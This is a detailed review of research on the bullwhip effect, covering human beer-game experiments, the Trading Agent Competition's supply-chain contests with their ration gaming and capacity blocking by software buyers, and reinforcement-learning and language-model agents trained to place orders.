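| Best rule announced to everyone | 5.4 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Best rule announced, three automated partners | 1.7 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| 12 cases of starting stock | 3.8 | 0.26 | 0.24 |

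Orders became much steadier in all three, but players still ignored most of their pipeline, even when they had just heard a rule that required them to count it.

The improvement seems to come from people reacting less strongly to shortages. When Croson and colleagues simulated a chain with the median settings from the first experiment and lowered only α, from 0.47 to 0.28, the factory's first peak fell from 16 cases to 10. They compare this to driving, where someone who expects the car in front to brake without warning has to react more sharply. The differences in α are only marginally significant, so this explanation is plausible but not established. Distrust does not seem to be what made people depart from 4 in the first place. About 72% of players in the first experiment did so before anything had gone wrong, as did 69% of those who knew their partners were programs that would follow the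 best rule.

The evidence for coordination risk is also weaker than the drop from 15.7 to 5.4 suggests, because announcing the best rule teaches players how to play as well as reassuring them about their partners. A cleaner test compares people who all know the rule, some playing with other people and some with automated partners guaranteed to follow it. Retailers are the fair comparison because only they faced steady incoming orders in both settings. The median standard deviation of their orders was 2.5 with human partners and 1.7 with automated ones, a difference that is not statistically significant.

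Instability can arise even without partners. In *Deterministic Chaos in an Experimental Economic System* (Sterman, 1988), 49 people each ran a simulated economy's capital-goods industry alone, with complete information on the screen. Demand rose once, by about a tenth, and only four of the 49 got supply and demand back into balance within 36 periods. About 40% of the rules fitted to their decisions were unstable.

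The extra stock in the fourth experiment had the most practical appeal. It cut median team cost from $9,151 to $1,890, because steadier orders saved far more than the extra beer cost to hold. Croson and colleagues call this buffer coordination stock, since it protects against partners' decisions rather than customer demand. The result depends on prices, and a firm whose goods spoil or are expensive to store might not save money.

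### A few players with enormous orders

One of the two teams left out of the first experiment had a wholesaler who ordered 30,000 cases in one week, although the retailer never ordered more than 36. Sterman's rule can't account for this, because it assumes a fixed target. Croson and colleagues got a much better fit by letting the target rise as incoming orders grew and deliveries slowed. About a fifth of the players showed signs of this kind of hoarding. It looks like ration gaming, but it gained the players nothing because they had no rival customers to compete with for supply.

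Such players make mean costs misleading. With the two extreme teams included, the median cost in the first experiment was $13,105 and the mean was $202,646.

A large replication had the same problem. Davis, Flicker and colleagues (2023) repeated ten prominent experiments, including Croson and Donohue's, in *A Replication Study of Operations Management Experiments in Management Science*. *Replication Report for “Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect”* (Katok and Hyndman, 2023) gives the results for 484 students at two universities. About half played the original game, with random demand from a known distribution, and the rest could also see other tiers' stock.

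| Players without shared information | Median variance of orders | Mean variance of orders |
|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | 17 | 33 |
| University of Texas at Dallas | 20 | 8,434 |
| University of Wisconsin-Madison | 31 | 1,148 |

In the replication, the typical player's orders varied at least as much as in the original experiment, which supports the finding of large swings. The replication tested the effect of sharing stock information, not whether variance rises from tier to tier, so it supports the finding of amplification less directly.

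In their *Response to Replication Report* (2022), Croson and Donohue suggest that the larger samples were more likely to include people with unusual strategies. They also point out that far more students now have learned about supply-chain swings in class and lived through the pandemic's shortages, though the medians give no evidence that this knowledge helped.

Comparisons of software with people depend heavily on which human figure is used. A program could beat the human mean by avoiding a few absurd orders and still do worse than the typical player.

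### Students and managers

Undergraduates playing for a few dollars may not order the way people who buy for a living do. Sterman's sample included executives, and his one-person experiment included corporate presidents and chief executives, but he did not report either group's results separately.

Croson and Donohue compared students with 20 members of a professional logistics association in Minnesota. They dropped one of the five professional teams, which also had the worst result, because its distributor and factory had colluded. Of the remaining 16 professionals, 15 gave too little weight to orders already in the pipeline. Order variance rose at 9 of the 12 links, but from retailer to factory it increased only about 2.3 times, compared with 5.4 times among the students.

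This is weak evidence for treating students and managers as interchangeable. The professionals were few, unpaid and self-selected, and many already knew the game, which could explain their milder swings just as well as professional experience could. The results do suggest that professional experience doesn't remove the bias. Croson and colleagues also cite a review of experiments from several fields, which found that professionals performed significantly differently from students in very few settings.

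A more serious concern is that real buyers have more time and information than players in the game, and software that lists every open order. Sterman finds it "not credible" that managers forget what they have on order. He thinks the problem in real markets is that the pipeline is spread among competing firms, none of which can see the total. In commercial construction, for example, each developer knows its own projects but not how many others are under way. A procurement agent with a perfect record of its own orders would still not know the total across firms.

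### A bias that needs the right conditions

The experiments with constant demand help separate a player's mistakes from the effects of those mistakes. People with automated partners ignored nearly as much of their pipeline as people in all-human teams, but their orders usually stayed within a case or two of 4. The automated partners corrected small errors and added none of their own. In a team of four people with the same bias, each over-order can use up the supplier's stock, the resulting delay looks like a new shortage, and the next player up the chain reacts to both.

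Software that counts every order it has placed but not yet received would remove the bias, but the delays and the uncertainty about what other buyers will do would remain. Testing a flawed buyer alongside partners that order steadily could also make it look safe, because its mistakes would have little chance to spread.

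## Tournaments of software buyers competing for scarce parts

The beer game leaves no room for ration gaming, which pays only when buyers compete for the same supplier's goods.

Suppose a supplier has 100 units and shares them out in proportion to orders, and two buyers each need 60. If both order 60, each gets 50. If one raises its order to 90, it gets its full 60 and the other gets 40. The other would then have to order 135 to get 60, and the first would have to respond with about 203. Each buyer has to order 1.5 times as much as its rival to get 60 units, so there is no point at which both can stop.

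If both buyers order 120 units, each gets 50, the same as if they had ordered only what they needed, but the supplier sees demand for 240 units when the real need is 120. The main deterrent to over-ordering is the risk that the supplier can fill the whole order. A buyer that can cancel an order or turn down an offer doesn't face that risk.

Since 2003, the Trading Agent Competition, an annual contest for trading software, has included a supply-chain game in which independently built programs compete for scarce parts. The game had attracted 75 teams from 25 countries by the time its organizers reviewed it in *Pushing the Limits of Rational Agents* (Collins, Ketter and Sadeh, 2010).

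### How the market worked

Six agents each run a computer manufacturer for 220 simulated days, with 15 seconds to make each day's decisions. They buy processors, motherboards, memory and hard disks from eight suppliers, assemble 16 models of computer, and bid against one another for customers' orders. Customer demand starts between 80 and 320 requests a day and then drifts up or down. Each agent begins with no stock and no money. The agent with the most money at the end wins, and leftover parts are worthless. Teams may not change their agents during a day's games, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *About the TAC SCM competition*.

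To buy parts, an agent sends a supplier a request, the supplier replies with an offer, and the agent accepts or rejects it the next day. In 2003 a supplier could make about 500 units of each of its components a day. Pardoe and Stone (2004), in *TacTex-03*, give the formula for its prices:

price = base price × (1 − 0.5 × free capacity ÷ total capacity)

Free and total capacity are both counted from the current day to the delivery date. A supplier with no orders charges half the base price, and one with no free capacity charges the full base price. Total capacity for delivery in 30 days is 15,000 units. If other agents have reserved 9,000 of them, the supplier charges 80% of the base price.

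Suppliers allocated scarce parts by random draw rather than in proportion to orders. Each supplier picked an agent at random, made an offer on the request at the top of that agent's list, and reserved the capacity to fill it. It repeated this until it had dealt with every request. If it couldn't deliver the full amount on time, it offered a smaller amount, a later date, or a choice of the two. The capacity stayed reserved until the agent replied, so even an agent that meant to turn down the offer could keep that capacity from its rivals for a day.

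### The rush of 2003

On day 0, the first day, no supplier had any orders, so every part was at its minimum price, half the base price. Customers would pay between 75% and 125% of the base price of a computer's parts, so an agent that bought on day 0 could expect to profit on almost every sale unless the manufacturers flooded the market.

In *Strategic Interactions in the TAC 2003 Supply Chain Tournament*, Estelle, Vorobeychik and colleagues used the game logs to trace how aggressive buying on day 0 spread among the agents. They also competed in the tournament, with an agent called Deep Maize that their team at the University of Michigan built. TacTex, built by Pardoe and Stone's team in Texas, was the first agent to buy this way. In its first qualifying game, in June 2003, it requested 8,000 of each component from every supplier. TacTex won that round with an average profit of $33.65 million,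 more than twice the runner-up's. More teams took up the practice during July, although nobody mentioned it on the competition's message boards. By the second practice tournament, all nine agents that finished above Deep Maize were placing huge orders on day 0.

Each early order made waiting more expensive for everyone else, because it used up capacity and pushed up later prices. TacTex also requested far more than it expected to buy. Its five requests for each component totaled 17,050 units, the most it could use. The next day, after receiving the first customer requests, it accepted only as many offers as it estimated it needed. If all six agents had done the same, they would have requested 102,300 units of each component from each supplier, or 93% of what the supplier could make in the whole game. The allocation rule differed from the one in the worked example, but requesting more than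 needed benefited the buyer under both.

The six agents could lose money if they all bought a year's worth of parts before they knew how many computers customers wanted. If demand was then low, they would cut their prices to recover what they could of the money they had already paid for parts. *Analysis and Design of Supply-Driven Strategies in TAC SCM* (Ketter, Kryzhnyaya and colleagues, 2004) describes a game with about 99 customer requests a day, half the usual number, in which every agent lost between $10 million and $40 million. In another game, with about 300 requests a day, every agent made money.

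They also compared 20 high-demand games with 20 low-demand ones. The correlation between the size of an agent's first-day orders and its final bank balance was 0.54 when demand was high and −0.32 when it was low. Luck also played a large part, because suppliers handled requests in random order. According to Ketter and colleagues, suppliers' first-day replies were enough to predict the winner in high-demand games.

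Heavy early buying also caused shortages. An agent might get plenty of processors but wait months for matching motherboards, and it couldn't build computers in the meantime. In the 2003 final, the six agents left 42% of customer demand unmet.

### Deep Maize blocks the rush

The Michigan team had designed Deep Maize to follow demand and buy steadily, which would work poorly if its rivals bought most of the parts on day 0. To stop them from doing so, the team decided that Deep Maize would ask each supplier for 85,000 units of each component by day 30, equal to 170 days' output.

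No supplier could deliver all 85,000 units by day 30, so it would offer Deep Maize either whatever it could deliver by then, at most 14,000 units, or the full order by about day 172. The supplier reserved enough capacity for the larger offer until Deep Maize replied, so any agent whose request it considered later that day could get parts only towards the end of the game. The next day, Deep Maize would accept the smaller offer and reject the larger one. The organizers had foreseen this trick and gave lower priority to agents that refused offers, but Deep Maize's team decided that the penalty was worth accepting.

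Rivals could have repeated their large orders a day later, when most of the capacity was free again. Pardoe and Stone acknowledge that TacTex was not programmed to do so.

Deep Maize first used the strategy in the second semifinal, in August 2003. Soon after the midpoint of the first game, someone asked in the chat room, "why we can't get hard disks?" The table shows the average day-0 orders placed with each supplier for each component, as a share of what the supplier could make in the whole game.

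| Round | Did Deep Maize block? | Units ordered on day 0 | Share of capacity | Average profit per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semifinal 1, heat 1 | Not playing | 59,390 | 54% | $2.97 million |
| Semifinal 1, heat 2 | No | 46,989 | 43% | −$3.05 million |
| Semifinal 2, heat 1 | Yes | 27,377 | 25% | $7.02 million |
| Semifinal 2, heat 2 | Not playing | 70,744 | 64% | −$17.51 million |
| Final | Yes | 27,172 | 25% | $4.05 million |

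Deep Maize came second in the final. The winner, RedAgent from McGill University, bought parts throughout the game and so depended less on buying them on day 0.

The fall in early orders is clear, but the effect on profit is harder to establish because each heat had different agents and different levels of demand. Across all these games, agents made an average of $3.97 million with blocking and lost an average of $4.02 million without it. The difference was only marginally significant. After adjusting for demand, Estelle and colleagues estimated an average profit of $5.20 million with blocking and an average loss of $1.41 million without it. Blocking helped most when demand was low. It seems to have reduced profits when demand was very high, as one would expect, since a large early stock is most valuable then.

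In simulations designed to isolate the effect, every manufacturer was a version of Deep Maize. Some bought aggressively on day 0, and the rest treated it like any other day. Each mix of the two strategies ran for at least 30 games. Without blocking, each additional aggressive buyer reduced the group's total profit by an average of $20.9 million.

They then looked for Nash equilibria, combinations of strategies in which no agent can do better by changing its own strategy alone. Without blocking, the only equilibrium with fixed strategies had four aggressive buyers and two ordinary ones. When all six instead chose at random with the same odds, the equilibrium was to buy aggressively 82% of the time, and each agent lost an average of $9.59 million. So each agent could make its best available choice while the group lost money.

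Adding an agent that blocked produced two equilibria in which agents chose their strategies at random. Buying was almost never aggressive in one, where the other agents made an average of $5.92 million, and almost always aggressive in the second, where they made $7.01 million. Aggressive requests did little harm because most of them failed. The most an agent could gain by switching strategies fell from $10.6 million to just under $1 million. Blocking was also in an agent's own interest. When all six agents were free to block, each did so 58% of the time in equilibrium.

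Deep Maize stopped its rivals' inflated orders by placing an even more inflated one, for 85,000 units. The order did not harm the simulated suppliers because they followed fixed rules. A real supplier might have hired staff or bought machines to fill it.

### Higher storage costs don't stop early buying

The organizers changed the rules for 2004 to discourage buying on day 0. They revised the suppliers' prices, split customers into market segments and charged agents for storing goods. Early buying remained very high in the qualifying round, so they raised the storage charge fivefold. Even then, excluding games with blocking, agents ordered 14% more on day 0 than in 2003, according to Kiekintveld, Vorobeychik and Wellman in *An Analysis of the 2004 Supply Chain Management Trading Agent Competition*.

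Researchers simulated 2,670 games over six months to find out whether the teams were wrong to buy so much on day 0. Each agent could choose how much to buy that day, and the storage charge varied from nothing to 200% of the goods' value a year. At 100%, the average charge in the tournament, agents in the most stable combinations of choices reserved between a third and half of all supplier capacity on day 0. The teams had bought somewhat more than this, but very large early orders were still the sensible choice.

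Higher storage charges reduced early buying, but raising them above 200% had little further effect. At 320%, agents still reserved about a third of capacity and nearly always lost money. Vorobeychik, Kiekintveld and Wellman later concluded in *Empirical Mechanism Design* (2006) that no reasonable storage charge was likely to have worked. A storage charge makes early buying more expensive, but an agent that waits still finds that its rivals have booked the suppliers' capacity.

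The new prices also made Deep Maize's trick unprofitable, because the smaller offers were now very expensive. In the final, an agent called FreeAgent used the trick selectively. It bought 61% of its processors on day 0, when they were cheap. Low prices mattered most for processors, which make up about half the cost of a computer's parts. For all other parts, FreeAgent sent large requests only to block its rivals, and bought what it needed later.

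Three rivals had a backup plan and placed large orders the next day. Two of them finished second and third, but the other, SouthamptonSCM, finished last with an average loss of $10.41 million. It never got the right mix of parts and ended its games with an average of about 13,700 processors and 43,900 other components unsold. FreeAgent won with an average profit of $10.28 million. Botticelli, from Brown University, turned down every offer it received on day 0 and sat out most of each game. Deep Maize, the previous year's blocker, was left with about 12,200 unsold processors and lost $5.12 million.

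The six agents left almost 40% of customer demand unmet while tens of thousands of parts sat in their warehouses. Blocking was only part of the reason for FreeAgent's success. It paid more than any other agent for non-processor parts, and Kiekintveld and colleagues attribute its lead over the next two agents mainly to the higher prices it got for its computers.

### Suppliers hold back capacity

For 2005 the organizers had each supplier hold back about half of its future capacity for later business, so no agent could book most of it on day 0. Suppliers also tracked the share of requested parts that each agent went on to buy. An agent whose share was too low paid higher prices and went to the back of the queue.

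*Market Efficiency, Sales Competition, and the Bullwhip Effect*, by Jordan, Kiekintveld and colleagues, compares the finals of all three years. It measures market efficiency as the total gain from trade divided by an estimate of the gain a central planner with full knowledge of supply and demand could have achieved.

| Final | Customer demand left unmet | Market efficiency | Manufacturers' share of the gains |
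|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 42% | 60% | 11% |
| 2004 | 40% | 54% | 9% |
| 2005 | 19% | 88% | 4% |

The 2004 semifinals reached 73% efficiency, but the final was much less efficient, which Jordan and colleagues attribute to FreeAgent's blocking. Blocking had raised average profits in 2003, so its effect on the whole market seems to depend on the rules and on how well other agents recover.

Better agents, as well as better rules, probably contributed to the improvement in 2005. Under the 2005 rules, six copies of the simple agent that came with the game software reached an efficiency of only 54%, so the new rules did not guarantee a good result by themselves. Suppliers' capacity also rose from 500 to 550 units a day.

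Collins and colleagues believe that the redesign removed the kinds of manipulation that could ruin the game. They led the redesign and so had an interest in its success, but the fall in unmet demand supports their view. Agents could still manipulate prices on a smaller scale, for example by making a few very low offers to mislead their rivals' forecasts.

Preventing the rush helped customers get their computers, but competition passed most of the gain to customers and suppliers rather than to the manufacturers. Price wars were common in the early rounds of 2005, until the tournament eliminated the agents that ran their factories at full capacity regardless of demand. In the final, three of the six agents lost money on average.

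### Larger order swings did not mean lower profits

Jordan and colleagues also looked for the bullwhip effect, but only in the 2005 final. They divided the standard deviation of daily orders for parts by that of customer demand. This ratio averaged 2.35, which corresponds to a variance ratio of about 5.5. The next table adds average profits from the University of Texas at Austin's *Scores for TAC 2005 Finals*.

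| Agent | Ratio of standard deviations | Approximate variance ratio | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| TacTex | 2.88 | 8.3 | $4.74 million |
| SouthamptonSCM | 2.30 | 5.3 | $1.60 million |
| Mertacor | 1.23 | 1.5 | $0.55 million |
| Deep Maize | 2.69 | 7.2 | −$0.22 million |
| MinneTAC | 1.41 | 2.0 | −$0.31 million |
| Maxon | 2.52 | 6.4 | −$1.99 million |

All six agents amplified swings in demand, and the one that amplified them most won the tournament. Across the final's games, amplification explained only 3.8% of the variation in agents' profits after adjusting for demand, and the relationship was slightly positive. How closely an agent's orders tracked customer demand explained about 17%, and agents whose orders tracked it better tended to earn more, even if those orders also swung more widely.

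This is partly because large, irregular orders can be profitable in this market. An agent that buys several weeks' worth of parts whenever a supplier has spare capacity pays less for them, and the supplier bears any cost of the uneven work. A high ratio here therefore isn't evidence that an agent failed to account for its pipeline inventory or misestimated demand.

Sixteen games among the same six agents are also too few to rule out a link with profit. Jordan and colleagues suspect that their measure was too simple and that the suppliers' limited response to demand weakened the effect.

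### Independent teams, but a single tier

In most experiments on ordering, one research group controls every automated buyer. In the tournaments, rival teams wrote the agents and had an incentive to exploit one another's weaknesses. Ketter, Collins and Gini found in *A Survey of Agent Designs for TAC SCM* that the designs differed a great deal. One agent was an expert system built on its designers' rules, another used fuzzy logic to set its prices, and several learned from records of past games. The rush of 2003 therefore can't have resulted from one lab's programming or from a model that all the buyers shared.

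But the strategies came mostly from people. Teams read the rules, studied the logs and rewrote their agents between rounds, and day-0 buying took several weeks to spread. The tournaments therefore show that software will carry out ration gaming when its designers expect to profit from it. They leave open whether an agent could come up with the idea by itself, as a trained or language-model buyer might, and how quickly its rivals would follow.

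The market also had only one tier of competing agents, the manufacturers. The suppliers and customers were fixed programs, so order swings could not build up from tier to tier. Much of the trouble in 2003 came from a pricing formula that, according to Estelle and colleagues, people generally came to see as a design flaw. Few real suppliers halve their prices for whoever asks first. Limited capacity and requests that cost nothing to make are much more common, and some real firms inflate their orders during shortages.

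In the Supply Chain Management League, a later contest still running in 2026, agents negotiate with their trading partners over many rounds. Its organizers now give entrants a framework for building agents with reinforcement learning.

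## Agents trained by reinforcement learning

People designed the strategies that software carried out in the tournaments, whereas a program trained by reinforcement learning finds its own strategy by practising in a simulator. Nobody tells it to account for orders it has placed but not yet received, or to keep a steady stock target, so whether it amplifies order swings depends largely on how its designers set up the training.

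### Why the beer game is hard to learn

An agent sees the costs of an order only weeks after placing it. If a retailer in the beer game orders too much in week 1, the beer arrives in week 5 and costs money for as long as it sits in stock. By then the retailer has placed several more orders, and the program has to work out which of them caused the cost. Shortages further up the chain lengthen this delay. In the versions of the game that Oroojlooyjadid, Nazari and colleagues studied in *A Deep Q-Network for the Beer Game* (2017), a retailer could wait 15 or 16 weeks for the full effect of an order.

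Each agent also sees only part of the supply chain. A wholesaler with 10 cases in stock and 20 on order is at risk of running out if the distributor has no beer, but the wholesaler's own records don't show whether it does.

The third difficulty is that when all four agents learn at once, the best policy for each changes as the others learn. Suppose the wholesaler learns to hold a large stock because the retailer's orders are erratic. Once the retailer has learned to order steadily, that stock wastes money, and the wholesaler has to learn again.

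Designers have to decide what data an agent gets when it places an order and how to score it in training. These choices are independent. An agent that gets data only from its own tier can still be trained on the whole chain's costs, because the simulator can add them up.

The costs that agents are trained to minimize can greatly affect what they order. Suppose every tier pays for the stock it holds, but only the retailer pays for backlog. Oroojlooyjadid and colleagues point out that wholesalers, distributors and factories trained on their own costs would then learn to order nothing, because this would reduce those costs to zero even as the retailer ran out of beer.

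### Evolved rules that could not amplify

*Computers Play the Beer Game* (Kimbrough, Wu and Zhong, 2002) was an early attempt to find ordering rules with a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection. Each agent ordered whatever its customer had just ordered, plus or minus a fixed number from 0 to 31. The program began with random sets of four rules, one for each tier, and ran every set through a 35-week game. It then copied the sets with the lowest team costs, swapped parts between them, made a few random changes and repeated the process.

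In the standard game, all four agents settled on ordering exactly what their customers ordered. Their costs were lower than those of the student teams in Kimbrough and colleagues' comparison. This is the timid chain described earlier, which never oscillates but, with the standard delays, leaves three of its four tiers permanently short.

When customers ordered a random amount between 0 and 15 cases, each agent learned to order one case more than its customer had ordered. The variance of orders was 26.1 at both the retailer and the wholesaler, 25.3 at the distributor and 26.9 at the factory. Kimbrough and colleagues concluded that their agents had eliminated the bullwhip effect.

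No rule available to the agents could amplify swings in orders. Adding a constant to a series of orders leaves its variance unchanged, and subtracting one can only reduce it, since orders can't fall below zero. Kimbrough and colleagues acknowledge that their rules ignored inventory, and that in the long run an agent ordering one extra case a week would build up stock without limit.

Within those limits, the search found useful rules. When delivery times varied randomly from zero to four weeks, the evolved rules cost 2,555 over 35 weeks, compared with 7,463 for repeating orders. But the experiment is very weak evidence about agents that are free to react to a shortage.

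### One trained agent among fixed partners

A deep Q-network is a neural network that estimates the total future cost of each order an agent could place, and the agent picks the order with the lowest estimate. Oroojlooyjadid and colleagues gave their network the agent's own records from the last 5 or 10 weeks. In the standard game, the agent could order up to 8 cases more or less than the order it had just received. Each agent trained on up to 60,000 games, placing 90% of its orders at random at the start and 10% by the end.

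After each game, they added a share of the partners' costs to the agent's own:

adjusted weekly cost = own cost that week + β × average weekly cost per partner

They had to find the weight β by trial and error. If it was too small, the agent minimized only its own cost, and if it was too large, the agent neglected its own cost to reduce everyone else's.

They trained only one agent at a time, alongside three partners that followed fixed formulas, so the partners' ordering rules never changed while the agent was learning. The table compares the chain's cost with the trained agent to its cost with a base-stock buyer in the same position. The figures are averages over the four positions.

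| Partners | Random demand, 0 to 8 | Random demand, around 10 | Standard jump, 4 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-stock rule | 13% higher | 6% higher | 42% higher |
| Sterman's formula for human players | 24% lower | 21% lower | 60% lower |
| Random orders | 6% higher | 23% lower | 7% lower |

The trained agent was most useful among partners that ordered as people do. A base-stock buyer uses a target that suits sensible partners, while the trained agent had practised with these particular ones. (The 42% gap is small in absolute terms, because both costs were close to zero.)

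A simpler version of the game suggests how the agent achieved some of its savings. The chain cost 6.64 a week with a trained factory and three human-like partners, compared with 31.52 when the factory used a base-stock policy. Only the retailer paid for backlog in this version, and the trained factory's own cost was zero, so it held essentially no stock. It probably saved money by shipping less than its partners ordered, which kept them from piling up beer they didn't need. A real factory that did this might lose customers to other suppliers.

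Oroojlooyjadid and colleagues aimed to reduce cost and say they were not interested in the bullwhip effect. Their results therefore don't establish that the trained agent's orders were steady.

Tuning and training the original agents also took about 329 days of processor time. Adapting a trained network to a new position or new costs took about 19 days. The journal version of *A Deep Q-Network for the Beer Game* also reports that a trained agent performed well under changed costs without retraining, and that results on real-world data were similar.

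### When every tier learns at once

Mousa, van de Berg and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Inventory Control Systems*, trained agents for all the tiers together using versions of proximal policy optimization. In this method, an agent places an order, compares the result with an estimate of how well it should have done from that position, and becomes more likely to repeat orders that beat the estimate. A second network, the critic, produces the estimate and is needed only during training.

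In independent proximal policy optimization (IPPO), each agent's critic receives information only from its own tier. The multi-agent version (MAPPO) also gives the critic the other agents' observations and orders. If the distributor changes its ordering policy, the wholesaler's critic can then account for the change instead of treating its effects as random variation. With either method, the trained agents order using only local information.

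Mousa and colleagues scored every agent on the average profit across all tiers. They tested the agents in 200 games of 30 periods, with random demand averaging 5 cases. The table compares the agents' profits with those of a planner who knew all future demand.

| Method | Share of the planner's profit | Average stock in the chain | Average backlog in the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner who knew all demand | 100% | 49 | 3 |
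| One trained agent controlling all tiers | 77% | 183 | 84 |
| MAPPO | 75% | 223 | 81 |
| IPPO, separate networks | 72% | 318 | 65 |
| IPPO, one shared network | 71% | 263 | 100 |
| Conventional optimization, split between tiers | 67% | 76 | 160 |

Four agents with local information did almost as well as one agent with full information, though they held more stock. In a branching chain, where one supplier served two customers, the shared network's score fell to 61%, compared with 69% for separate networks and 81% for conventional optimization. The shared network also did much worse when demand sometimes doubled or dropped to zero. Mousa and colleagues suggest that sharing a network may work only when every tier faces similar conditions.

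More recent work tries to make such agents easier to trust and to scale. In *Leveraging Graph Neural Networks and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Control*, Kotecha and del Rio Chanona (2024) have each agent adjust two settings of a conventional ordering rule, the stock level that triggers an order and the level to order up to. A manager can interpret these settings more easily than a network that outputs only a quantity. During training, another network represents which firms supply which. They warn that if the critic is given all the available data, agents may learn patterns that don't hold outside the simulator, so they condense the data and add random noise to the critic's estimates.

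The tournaments showed that high profits don't rule out large order swings. Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured the swings directly in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, a study of language models that used IPPO and MAPPO agents as baselines. In a 20-week game with random demand between 0 and 8, both types of trained agent amplified demand (p < 0.001) and gave too little weight to goods on order (p < 0.001 for IPPO and p = 0.021 for MAPPO). Neither effect was significant for a formula that set its target from recent sales.

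The programs therefore developed the best-known human bias despite having no human psychology. Jiang and colleagues don't report how large the amplification was, and a small p-value means only that the rise in variance was too consistent to attribute to chance.

These agents amplified swings while earlier ones had seemed successful, which could partly reflect what the studies measured. Mousa and colleagues compared profit, stock and backlog, so their agents may have amplified swings too. The reward could also explain the amplification. Jiang and colleagues rewarded each agent for its own tier's profit, so a tier lost nothing directly by sending erratic orders to its supplier. The MAPPO agents still amplified demand even though their critic used information from the whole chain, so having that information in training evidently isn't enough by itself to prevent amplification.

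A third possible explanation is incomplete training. Stock on the shelf affects costs at once and goods on order affect them weeks later, so a program may learn to respond to stock before it learns to respond to orders. If so, longer training would shrink the bias. Nobody has yet varied the score, the length of training and the number of learners one at a time in the same game.

### Training a language model on all four tiers

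Long and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to Qwen-3 4B, a small language model that could already play the game without practice. They did without a critic, because it is hard to estimate future costs reliably from one tier's records when the effects of an order take weeks to appear. Their method, group relative policy optimization, compares games with one another instead:

1. Four copies of the model, one for each tier, play a group of complete games. The model chooses its answers partly at random, so the games turn out differently.
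2. The training program scores every order by the costs that followed.
3. It compares each score with the scores for the same tier and week in the other games.
4. It adjusts the model so that orders with above-average scores become more likely and those with below-average scores less likely. Orders from all four tiers adjust the same model.
5. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its original version. The program then starts again with a new group of games.

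The comparison in step 3 uses the formula

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose the wholesaler's costs from week 10 on are $300, $400, $500 and $600 in four games. The average is $450 and the standard deviation is about $112. Lower costs mean higher scores, so the advantages are 1.3, 0.4, −0.4 and −1.3. The model becomes more likely to repeat what the wholesaler ordered in week 10 of the cheapest game. That order may have been poor and later orders made up for it, so the program needs many games to distinguish good orders from lucky ones.

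In some training games, weekly demand followed a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, with an average between 5 and 20 cases. In others it followed a bell curve with an average between 8 and 20 and a standard deviation between 2 and 6, cut off at 0 and 50. Long and colleagues then tested the model on the usual jump in weekly demand from 4 to 8 cases. Neither training distribution has such a jump built in, so the model could not have succeeded by memorizing the test.

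They tried four ways of scoring an order:

| Whose costs counted | Which weeks counted |
|---|---|
| The whole chain's | The whole game |
| The whole chain's | From the order to the end of the game |
| The agent's own | The whole game |
| The agent's own | From the order to the end of the game |

The last worked best, and the main results come from it. Counting only later weeks makes sense, since an order in week 15 can't affect costs in week 5. It is more surprising that using own-tier costs worked.

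| 30 runs of the 25-week game | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | $1,585 | $952 |
| Coefficient of variation | 26% | 13% |
| Cost of the worst run | $2,847 | $1,353 |

Even the worst run after training cost less than the average run before training. Adding a spending limit to the trained model brought only a small further gain.

The trained chain still fell some way short of the best possible result. With the standard game's delays and starting stock, four buyers who just repeat their customers' orders would incur $528 in costs over 25 weeks. Long and colleagues used a shorter order delay, which should reduce that cost further if their game began with the usual 12 cases per tier.

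The narrower spread also measures how closely the runs agree, not how steady orders are within a run. Four agents that always overreacted in the same way would have a small spread too. The fall in cost suggests that order swings shrank, but Long and colleagues give no variance ratio for the trained chain. They report that no order reached 100 cases, which is a loose limit when customers want 8.

### Pooled experience or a shared goal?

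Long and colleagues also trained four separate models, each on its own tier's experience and costs. Orders still varied widely between runs, some orders in the later weeks were extreme, and the average cost was higher than with the untrained model. Firms that each trained an agent this way could pay for the training and end up worse off.

Long and colleagues attribute the failure to optimizing each tier on local costs. But their best pooled model was also scored on local costs, so an order that saved the retailer $10 and cost the wholesaler $50 would still count as good. The clearest difference is that the pooled model learned from all four tiers, while the models that failed each learned from one.

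The next table arranges the experiments with several learners by whether the tiers shared a model and what their agents were scored on.

| | Scored on own tier | Scored on the whole chain |
|---|---|---|
| One shared model or network | Long and colleagues: mean cost fell by 40%. Jiang and colleagues, IPPO: swings amplified | Long and colleagues: worked less well than own-tier scoring. Mousa and colleagues: 71% of the planner's profit |
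| A separate one for each tier | Long and colleagues: worse than no training | Mousa and colleagues: 72% of the planner's profit |

Pooling might help because a shared model gets four times as many orders to learn from in each game. It might also make partners easier to predict, since all four tiers change in the same way at the same time. Neither explanation requires the model to have learned to put the chain's interests first, and no experiment so far distinguishes between them.

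Sharing one network across tiers does not always prevent amplification. Jiang and colleagues trained IPPO with one network for all tiers and scored each tier on its own profit, much as Long and colleagues did, and it amplified demand. The two results may be compatible, because one study measured cost and the other measured order variance. The learners were also very different, since a language model already encodes some information about inventory before this training, while a small network is trained from scratch.

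Long and colleagues did not report results for separate language models scored on the whole chain's costs. Mousa and colleagues' results with small networks suggest that this could work. In the simple chain, separate networks with a shared score did as well as a shared network, and in the branching chain they did better. Testing this with language models would matter in practice because firms might agree on a common goal without agreeing to use the same model.

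### Could separate firms train together?

Pooled training can require little data from firms. Long and colleagues trained their model entirely in a simulator, on invented demand, so no company had to share its records. Mousa and colleagues also confine information sharing to the simulator. After training, each firm's agent can place orders using only that firm's own stock, backlog and deliveries.

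But the simulator has to resemble the real chain, so whoever builds it needs to know each firm's costs, delays and demand. Kotecha and del Rio Chanona list privacy, proprietary information and incompatible computer systems among the obstacles. Another obstacle is commercial, because a supplier that knows how much a shortage costs its customer can work out how much the customer would pay to avoid one.

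A manufacturer and its distributors might accept that risk, since they could share the savings. Competitors at the same tier have less to gain from cooperating and a reason to take each other's supplies, and competition law may restrict what they can tell one another. In the branching chain of Mousa and colleagues, two customers drew on one supplier, but every agent received the same score, so none could gain at another's expense. None of these experiments tests whether rival buyers trained on their own profits would learn ration gaming.

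A software company could avoid most of the disclosure by training one model on many invented supply chains and selling it to firms at every tier. The model of Long and colleagues handled a demand pattern unlike those in its training, which is encouraging, but it was tested only with copies of itself. A firm that bought such a model might have suppliers that used a different one or still employed people to place orders, and the model would not have been trained with either.

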